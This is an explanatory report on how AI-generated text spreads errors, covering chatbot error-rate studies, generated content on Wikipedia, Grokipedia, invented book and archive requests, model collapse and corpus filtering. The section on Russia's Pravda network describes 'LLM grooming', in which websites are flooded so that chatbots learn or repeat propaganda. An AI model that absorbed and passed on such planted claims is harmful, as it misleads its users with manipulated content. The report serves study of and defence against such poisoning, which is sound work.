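This single case, which had no control, shows that such an error can pass from a few web pages to several chatbots and into a journal, but not how often this happens. A second invented disease with no pages about it would have been a useful control, because a chatbot might have guessed what "bixonimania" was from its name. The mention of blue light is good evidence that at least some answers weren't guesses of this kind, since nothing in the name suggests it. A third invented disease, with equally false papers but no jokes in them, would have shown whether the warning signs made any difference. A researcher, not a model, invented the original error, so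 the experiment shows only that errors in generated text could spread the same way.

### How often are the answers wrong?

Broader tests measure how often chatbots give bad answers, whatever the cause. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

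That number covers several kinds of fault, though news reports often quoted it as the share of false answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as links that were missing or did not support the claim, affected 31 percent of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20 percent, which is the better figure for how often the chatbots misinformed people. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters were not neutral judges, since they compete with chatbots for the same audience, but they published their criteria.

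Some of the errors had nothing to do with generated text. ChatGPT, for instance, named Francis as the current pope after his death, an error that old pages or old training data are enough to explain.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, did better in a test of short factual questions. *The New York Times* reported in April 2026 that Oumi, an AI company, had run the SimpleQA benchmark through Google. The summaries were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes.

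Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 percent in October to 56 percent in February. A user who tried to check a correct answer would often have failed to confirm it. At Google's scale, an error rate of 9 percent also means a very large number of false answers, although people usually ask questions unlike those in SimpleQA, which its designers chose to be hard for models.

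Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October, 14 percent of all answers were wrong or out of date, including about one in three from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Voting rules and deadlines differ by state and change between elections, so outdated pages probably caused more of these errors than generated pages did.

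These error rates should be compared with those of ordinary search, which can also mislead people, but few tests do this. Marcos Fernández-Pichel and colleagues compared the two on health questions in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Search engines led to a correct answer for 50 to 70 percent of the questions, and language models answered about 80 percent correctly. The search engines did worse mainly because many of their results did not answer the question. A person who finds no answer knows it, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may stop looking.

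The comparison suggests that chatbots are not generally less accurate than search. But their errors are harder to notice, and in the tests of news answers and AI Overviews, the links often didn't help.

### Flooding or data voids?

The dispute over Russia's Pravda network is the best test so far of where false answers come from. The network consists of about 150 websites that automatically republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspected that they were meant for software. Under this theory, known as "LLM grooming", the operators flood the web so that chatbots will find or learn their claims.

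In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported evidence for the theory. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, asking about each claim in three ways. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later the same year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and analysed 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to Pravda sites, and in most of those the chatbot warned that the claim was doubtful or disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that established news outlets had published little about.

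The two rates differ partly because they come from different kinds of questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims that it knew the network had promoted, and one version of each question imitated a person who wanted to spread the claim. Its 33 percent rate therefore applies when someone already has a particular falsehood in mind, and doesn't measure how often ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine produce Russian propaganda.

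If volume alone got Pravda's claims into chatbots' answers, the claims should also appear in answers to broad questions, where the network competes with thousands of news reports. Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of this, which favours data voids as the explanation. But their sample was small and could not show what models may have learned in training.

The two explanations also overlap, since the network's operators can look for a void and fill it deliberately. But filling a void doesn't take millions of articles. Chatbots first answered questions about bixonimania when there were only two blog posts about it.

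## What has generated text done to Wikipedia, libraries and archives?

Generated text makes up a small part of English Wikipedia, and its most common fault there is citing real sources that don't support its claims. It has done more harm to some editions in less widely spoken languages, where few people could correct it. Libraries and archives now also receive requests for books and records that never existed.

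Reference works matter more than their size suggests because people check other claims against them. A reader can catch an error in a blog by looking the matter up in an encyclopedia, but if the encyclopedia has the same error, the check seems to confirm it.

Software relies on reference works too. Chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits so quickly that even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation, according to a panel discussion summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Developers may also give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Wikipedia made up only about 0.6 percent of the text OpenAI collected for its 2020 model, GPT-3, but 3 percent of the text used in training. The model went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times during training, but through less than half of its largest collection of web pages.

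### How much of Wikipedia is generated?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made an early estimate. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles that editors had created in August 2024. To calibrate the detectors, they set each one to flag about 1 percent of a sample from before March 2022, when few people were writing with language models. GPTZero then flagged 5.36 percent of the new articles. Subtracting the 1 percent of expected false alarms gives the estimate:

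5.36 − 1.00 = 4.36 percent

Brooks and colleagues call this a lower bound, since detectors also miss generated text. But some flagged articles were machine translations of text that people had written. GPTZero flagged 156 articles and Binoculars flagged 96, but they agreed on only 45. In the older sample, the two detectors never wrongly flagged the same article, so those 45 were very probably machine-written or machine-translated.

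The edit histories of the 45 articles suggest that eight were written to promote a business or something similar, and eight to push a political viewpoint. One described an English country estate and its supposedly notable former residents. A moderator deleted it after finding that nearly all its links were dead, that one was labelled "fictional", and that the house was for sale. Other creators seemed to know their subject, such as snakes or fungi, and used a model as a writing aid.

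New articles are only a small part of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates from changes in word frequencies that language models had affected about 1 to 2 percent of the text in certain categories.

Better evidence on accuracy comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose courses bring in about 19 percent of English Wikipedia's new active editors. It ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, which flagged 178 of them. None of the flagged articles were from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

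Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education had expected made-up sources, but only 7 percent of the flagged articles had any.

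These are quotation errors, which Baethge and Jergas found in about 17 percent of quotations in medical papers. Wiki Education does not report a similar check of unflagged articles, so some of the errors may be typical of beginners. But inexperience alone can't easily explain a failure rate close to 100 percent. A reader who follows the link cannot tell from the source whether an unsupported sentence is true.

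Sentences that people wrote themselves can also be based on generated text. The French news site *Next* keeps a list of French-language news sites that are mostly generated. Truong reports in *IA et faux médias* (2026) that the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026).

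Probably nobody checked the pages that these references lead to. The list seems reliable, since Wikipedia's volunteers checked an earlier batch of about 800 sites and found none wrongly listed. They are removing references to 31 of the sites during December 2026, one site a day. At that pace, clearing all 2,187 sites would take about six years.

### How Wikipedia's editors responded

In 2023 a few volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the founders, explains in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that they had noticed unnatural prose in articles and managed to reproduce its style with ChatGPT. They first looked for stock phrases but now also check edit histories and sources. 林 describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* in which a generated passage cited real German and French sources. Both were off topic, and the French one was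 about a different organism.

Style alone is a poor guide to whether an article was generated. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90 percent of the time when judging this. If such a person read 1,000 new articles, of which 50 were generated, and correctly judged 90 percent of each kind, they would catch 45 generated articles but also suspect 95 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of their suspicions would be wrong.

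In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators skip the usual week of discussion when deleting generated pages that nobody reviewed. The page must contain clear evidence of this, such as a reference that cannot exist or a phrase like "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and a high score from a detector is not enough.

The rule suits the crudest cases, but Wiki Education's results suggest that these are a minority. A page that cites real, relevant sources will usually survive until someone reads those sources. Even then, editors may disagree about whether to delete it, and some reversed several of Wiki Education's deletion proposals.

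The rules then became broader. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, editors should not generate new articles from scratch with AI, but the guideline did not cover additions to existing articles (quoted in Willison, 2025). In February 2026, German Wikipedia's editors voted for a general ban, with almost two-thirds in favour (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

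English Wikipedia followed on 20 March. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The current rule, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models to "generate or rewrite article content". Editors may still use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and to help translate articles from other editions.

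Since September 2026 the editing software has also warned people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot, and a filter has checked for citations that seem to come from a chatbot. Neither tool can catch someone who retypes the text or removes the traces.

The best evidence on whether such measures work again comes from Wiki Education, which began screening its participants' edits in the second half of 2025. When Pangram flags a passage, the participant gets an automatic email, and staff remove the text if it is in a live article. To restore it, the participant has to find a passage in a source that supports each claim. Based on earlier trends, staff expected about 25 percent of participants to add generated text to live articles that autumn, but Pangram flagged only 5 percent for doing so.

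Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of students' contributions flagged by the detector peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10 percent. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. Some students may have learned to disguise generated text, and Wiki Education has no good way of measuring what the detector misses. Its students also have teachers and staff who follow up each alert. Most new editors don't have that support, so the results are weak evidence of how many people obey the March rule elsewhere on Wikipedia.

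### Editions with hardly anyone to correct them

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. People who did not know the language created most of the articles, first with experimental translation programs and later with tools such as Google Translate. Many of the results were nonsense, including an article that gave Canada's population as 41.

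Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, became the only active administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia and deleted most of its roughly 1,500 articles, but machine translations kept arriving. In 2025 he asked the Wikimedia movement's language committee to close the edition, arguing that it could misrepresent the language and had no community to look after it. The committee agreed. Any usable articles were to move to the Incubator, a site where volunteers can develop new editions.

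Other small editions have similar problems. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers working in four African languages estimate that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in their editions are uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers clean up such articles, and their estimates don't come from a random sample.

The mistakes can also get back into the translation programs:

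1. A program that has learned from very little Greenlandic produces faulty sentences.
2. Someone who cannot read them posts them on Wikipedia, and nobody corrects them.
3. Developers collect Greenlandic text to train a new program. Little else is available online, so Wikipedia makes up a large part of it.
4. The new program learns the mistakes as normal Greenlandic, and people use it to create more articles.

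The loop matters much more in Greenlandic, where a thousand bad articles could make up most of the Wikipedia edition, than in English, where they would be a tiny share of more than seven million. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, told MIT Technology Review that it was hard to imagine this having no consequences for AI models.

Trosterud's view is plausible, but it is a prediction. To test it, someone would have to train the same translation program with and without the faulty articles and compare the results. Developers can leave a bad edition out of the training data, but they would need a speaker of the language to tell them it is bad.

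### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI deliberately built a generated encyclopedia, whereas the one in Greenlandic came about through neglect. Grokipedia went online in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by the company's language model, Grok. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. According to Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), a study of about 1.4 million Wikipedia pages on notable people found that Grokipedia covered only 12 percent of those people at its launch, mostly the better-known ones.

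Musk and other defenders argue that Wikipedia's editors have a left-wing bias and that a model can weigh the evidence more fairly. The first claim has some support. David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a 2024 report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found that Wikipedia's articles tend to mention right-of-centre public figures in somewhat more negative terms. Defenders can also point out that a model writes about neglected subjects and updates articles faster than volunteers. But none of this shows that Grok is less biased, and one company controls the model that settles every dispute.

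Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Grokipedia's articles were much longer, but much of their content derived from Wikipedia. The two differed more on elected officials and controversial topics than on other subjects. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. These included the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars, which it cited dozens of times.

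Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result when they used quality ratings by outside researchers instead of Wikipedia's own list of unreliable sources, which Musk's supporters would call part of the alleged bias. Dozens of citations are very few among hundreds of thousands of articles. However, rating websites can't show whether the cited pages support the sentences, and unsupported sentences were the main fault in the articles that Wiki Education checked.

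In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The model cited it on narrow subjects, such as the ownership of an Iranian foundation and the career of the historian Richard Evans, and repeated details about Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be false. It did not cite Grokipedia when asked about well-known falsehoods, such as those about HIV. This pattern looks like the effect of data voids, as with the Pravda network, although a dozen or so questions are too few to be sure.

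In a larger count, which the search-marketing company Ahrefs gave to *The Verge*, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in about 263,000 of its answers to 13.6 million prompts (2 percent) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21 percent). When a chatbot cites both, the reader may take them for independent sources, although the Grokipedia article may be a reworking of the Wikipedia one. This is circular reporting, the same process that gave the coati its false name.

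### Requests for books and records that never existed

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, including "Tidewater Dreams", supposedly by the Chilean-American novelist Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and had not checked it, and the newspaper had received it in a ready-made supplement. Readers could then have asked librarians and booksellers for the nonexistent books.

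People also ask librarians for titles that a chatbot gave them. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* in December 2025 that ChatGPT had generated an estimated 15 percent of the reference questions the library received by email. Some were requests for invented books or historical documents. The estimate covers only one library, and many of the questions may have been about works that exist.

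A false book title is fairly easy to dismiss, because publishers' lists and library catalogues cover most published books. But an archive holds letters, files and photographs that exist in only one copy, and its catalogue may list a whole box of papers under one heading. Staff may have to look through several boxes for a document, and failing to find it does not prove that it never existed.

In late 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives include records of prisoners of war, published a notice warning that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and similar tools can invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and research platforms. It advised people to use its online catalogues or published scholarly work instead.

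The notice also stated that a missing record does not mean the Red Cross is withholding information. The citation might be incomplete, another institution might hold the document, or a model might have invented it. Someone looking for a relative who disappeared in a war may find this hard to accept, especially if a chatbot has given them a precise file number. Archives do keep some records closed, so when they truthfully say they don't have a file, it can sound like a cover-up.

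## What happens when models are trained on generated text?

A model trained only on earlier models' output tends to lose variety and accuracy with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. But developers don't train their models that way. When they add generated text to human-written text, average performance mostly holds up, though rare facts may still disappear. A model can also learn a particular false statement in a single round of training without getting worse overall.

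### The simplest case

Suppose someone measures the heights of N people, calculates the mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and throws the measurements away. A program then draws N new heights from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same mean and variance. It estimates both again from the new heights, uses those estimates to draw another N heights, and keeps repeating these two steps.

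The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is:

s² = (1/N) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this is slightly too small. The sample mean x̄ comes from the same heights, so they lie a little closer to it than to the true mean. The expected value of s² is (1 − 1/N) times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. If the original variance is σ², then after n rounds:

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

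With N = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent after 500. A few runs with a large variance pull up this average, and the median run has only about 13 percent left after 100 rounds. The mean of the distribution also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects the bias in each variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. The expected variance stays constant only because a shrinking share of runs have an ever larger variance. Bigger samples slow the collapse, but *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that to prevent it, the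 sample size has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of training rounds.

### Why rare facts go first

The same thing happens with facts. Imagine a corpus of M statements, and a model that reproduces each fact as often as it occurs there. The next corpus consists of M statements from this model. If a fact makes up a share q of the statements, the probability that the new corpus omits it is:

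(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−Mq)

Here Mq is the expected number of times the fact appears. Once the fact is missing, the next model can't learn it, so the fact can't return.

| Expected mentions in the corpus | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never |

Nobody chooses which facts to drop. Facts that only one page records, such as an obscure person's birthday, are the most vulnerable, and models also hallucinate about them the most. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups.

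Real language models may fail to learn a fact from a single mention, and the software that runs them often favours likely tokens. Both effects should make rare facts disappear faster than in the table.

### The experiment that made the idea known

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation for every 64-token passage in the collection, which produced an artificial corpus of the same size. They trained the next model on this corpus and used it to generate another, and so on.

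The most quoted example in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" begins with a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled paragraph about church architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The measurements were less dramatic. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined the results in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when each generation was also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles.

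The generated text became less varied because more of it consisted of sequences to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. It also contained new errors, in the form of sequences that the first model would never have produced. Beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, may have exaggerated the loss of variety.

### What if generated text is added instead?

In the main version of this experiment, each generated corpus replaced the previous one. On the web, old pages mostly stay online. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared accumulating data with replacing it.

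Researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which served as the "real" data. Each model then generated a new set of stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of text doesn't fully explain this difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when each new set was larger than the one it replaced.

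Linear regression shows why. Each model in a series learns a rule that predicts a number from d inputs, using T noisy examples. The first model learns from real examples, and every later one from examples that earlier models have labelled, with new random noise of variance σ² each time. The first model's expected error is:

K = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each set of examples replaces the last, the error after n rounds is K × n, which grows without limit. If the sets accumulate, it is:

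K × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < K × π²/6 ≈ 1.64K

When the set from round i is added, it makes up only 1/i of the corpus, so its noise shifts the fitted rule by 1/i as much. The error is squared, so each round adds a term of 1/i², and the sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6. If each generated corpus instead replaces the last one but grows each round, the terms are 1/i, and their sum rises slowly but without limit.

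| Rounds | Replaced | Replaced by a growing corpus | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

(Errors are in multiples of K.)

In a further test with images of faces, however, the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

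A bounded error is still worse than the error from training on the same number of real examples, which would have fallen to about K/n. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, so by that definition the models in the last column collapsed too.

### Does more data still help?

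Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and generated examples. Their question was whether a model keeps improving as the mixture grows. For large corpora in the simplest version of their linear-regression model, the error is about:

σ²d/N + p²c²

N is now the total number of examples, p is the share that is generated, and c² measures how much the rule behind the generated examples differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The generated examples all contain the same systematic error, so it doesn't average out.

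Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that as little as 1 percent of generated data can cause collapse. A small share of generated data does eventually stop a model from improving, but by then the error is already small. With 100 inputs, and σ² and c² both equal to 1, the second term is 0.0001 at 1 percent and doesn't overtake the first until the corpus has a million examples. At 10 percent, the second term is 0.01 and overtakes the first at 10,000 examples.

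They also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories and found that moderate amounts of generated text slowed the models' improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show that.

These results don't contradict those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling. Much of the wider dispute also comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data. They predict that models trained on a growing mixture of real and generated text will not fail catastrophically, but that some rare data will be lost, though they can't tell how much. Two of them also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their assessment is not independent.

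They also calculate how long total collapse, when only one possible output remains, would take in a simple model like the one above. The number of rounds is proportional to the size of the corpus times the variety of its contents. Since the web may contain about a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Rare facts, however, can vanish in the first round.

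Work from 2026 hasn't ended the disagreement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of generated data can start a collapse from which recovery is "nearly impossible". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that collapse is inevitable when generated data replace all real data, but finds that even 1 percent of real data makes a qualitative difference. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), says the standard remedy is to keep real human data in the corpus. It also cites evidence that models become more fragile if the generated text they train on comes from only a few sources.

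### How laboratories build their corpora

AI laboratories come closer to accumulating training data than to replacing it. No major developer discards its human-written text and trains the next model only on the last one's output. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion.

But laboratories don't train on everything they collect either. They filter it and choose a sample, and if that sample doesn't grow as fast as the supply of generated text, the share of it written by humans may keep shrinking. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilise in this case too, but nobody had proved it when they wrote. They knew of no work linking accumulation to the loss of rare data, so the encouraging results apply mainly to average error.

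Developers also add generated text to training data on purpose. Meta led the largest study of this practice, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. It compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of generated text: existing pages that a model rewrote in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters that a model wrote from outlines or keywords.

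A mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages worked best. With large corpora, models trained on this mixture reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Rewritten pages by themselves were no better than ordinary ones. The textbooks by themselves were notably worse, and a corpus that was two-thirds textbooks was also worse than ordinary pages. Making one-third of the corpus textbooks eventually helped.

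The speed-up may be smaller in practice, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web pages, whereas laboratories usually filter theirs. They also tested only one round of rewriting, so their results don't cover what happens when models trained on rewritten pages rewrite the next corpus.

It makes sense that rewriting is safer than writing from nothing, because each rewritten page starts from something a person probably wrote. But a rewritten page can lose a qualification, as summaries of scientific papers often do. A test of how well a model predicts text may not detect the loss.

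Another approach is to check generated text before using it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system that generates many questions, selects some, and has a strong "verified labeler" supply the answers. Each new model is trained on all the verified answers collected so far. This should work best when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, and less well for a fact that appears on only one web page.

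### How a nonsense phrase got into language models

Model collapse makes models lose information. Learning false claims is a separate problem, and copying makes it worse because a false claim on 100 pages is much less likely to disappear from a corpus than a true one on a single page.

The best-documented case is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated accidents:

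1. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* published two papers in two-column layout. When someone later digitised them, the software read across the gap and joined "vegetative" in the left column to "electron microscopy" in the right.
2. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. The authors probably meant scanning electron microscopy, a standard technique. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

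Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it. Based on what is known about these models' training data, the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages.

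GPT-3 was a much better model than GPT-2, so this was not model collapse. It was trained on far more text, including more of the web's mistakes. Both accidents happened before GPT-3 existed, so no language model needed to have written any of that text.

A model that completes a test snippet from a badly scanned paper with the scan's words has memorised the phrase, but it may not use the phrase in ordinary writing about microscopes. The models tested are also old now. Newer ones may have been trained on articles explaining the mistake, though it's hard to say whether that would make them avoid the phrase or only reinforce it.

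By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist first reported it in 2022, after noticing it in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. That paper matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship, and Springer Nature retracted it in 2024. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov suspected that a model had picked up the phrase from the bad scan and that the same network of authors had then copied the generated text. But most of the papers he found had authors from Iran, so some may instead contain the same mistranslation. Nobody has shown how many of the 22 papers contain the phrase because of a language model.

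Publishers did not always treat the phrase as a mistake. When it appeared in a 2024 paper on cellulose from bacteria grown in date syrup, Elsevier told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

Removing such a phrase from a corpus is hard. The developer would first have to know about it, and a filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the error. A more plausible falsehood, such as the invented disease bixonimania, would be less likely to attract attention.

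### Filtering generated text out

Web pages make up much of a typical training corpus, and about a quarter of them now contain generated or AI-edited text. Developers' quality filters remove some of these pages, but generated text still seems to get through. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on two filtered public corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated share of generated text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern.

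FineWeb-Edu's filter scores pages for educational value, and the average score hardly changed over the years. Generated text is usually fluent and well organised, so such a filter may well score it higher than other text. The filter also doesn't check whether a page is true.

Developers can also screen for generated text directly. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes this based on simulated training over several generations. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes scoring a whole corpus for contamination before training, on the grounds that developers must presume any large collection of web pages contains an unknown amount of generated text.

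Detectors would leave a good deal of generated text in a corpus. Suppose a third of the pages contain generated text, and a detector catches 70 percent of these while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. If a developer deleted every flagged page, the generated share would fall from 33 to about 14 percent. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the error that more data can't remove would drop to about a sixth of its previous level, provided the remaining generated text was no worse than what was deleted. The developer would also lose 5 percent of the human-written pages.

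Those pages may not be a random selection. *Position* (2026), which is about communities with little text online, warns that detectors may be biased against uncommon uses of language. A filter meant to prevent the loss of rare material could then cause it. The problem is worst for small languages, where a few generated pages can outweigh the human-written ones, as they did on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

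Choosing pages by site instead has a similar drawback. Visokay and colleagues found that nearly four-fifths of the increase in generated pages since December 2021 came from the least-linked sites, so a developer could avoid much of it by leaving those sites out. But those sites include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Zurich city council, which may have published things nobody else has written down.

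### Keeping text from before 2023

The simplest way to get text without chatbot output is to use old text. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers need continued access to human-written material, and that those who collected web pages before language models became common have a "first mover advantage".

In June 2025, John Graham-Cumming, a former executive at the internet company Cloudflare, announced a catalogue of text, images and video from before generated content spread. The site, lowbackgroundsteel.ai, is named after steel made before the first nuclear explosions (Edwards, 2025, *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we're hoarding pre-AI content*). Later steel contained traces of radioactive fallout, which made it unsuitable for some sensitive instruments.

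Schaeffer and colleagues think no special effort is needed, because the leading laboratories already have such data. Newcomers can use Common Crawl's public archive, which includes pages from long before ChatGPT. But the archive contains only what its crawler collected, so it's no substitute for preserving other kinds of material.

Text also becomes less useful for training as it ages. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of three web corpora and tested it on text from every other year. Each model predicted text less well the further it was from its training year, and did worse on later text than on earlier text. Generated pages may contribute, because models trained on older text have seen little of the style of generated text. But they can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three corpora ends in 2022 and shows the same pattern.

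An archive of older text also preserves its errors. The mistaken phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was online before GPT-3, so a new model could still learn it from a corpus that ends in 2022.

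## Have readers, courts and governments been misled?

Some have. At least one American court relied on precedents that did not exist, and several governments have published reports with fabricated references, although they mostly stood by the reports' conclusions. In experiments, people readily believe a chatbot's false explanations. But people who research a political question with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine. The fear that whole societies will come to know less rests mainly on theoretical models.

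### Do people learn less from a chatbot than from search?

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun think people gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, at least when the goal is to understand a subject in depth. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They looked the subject up with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote their advice.

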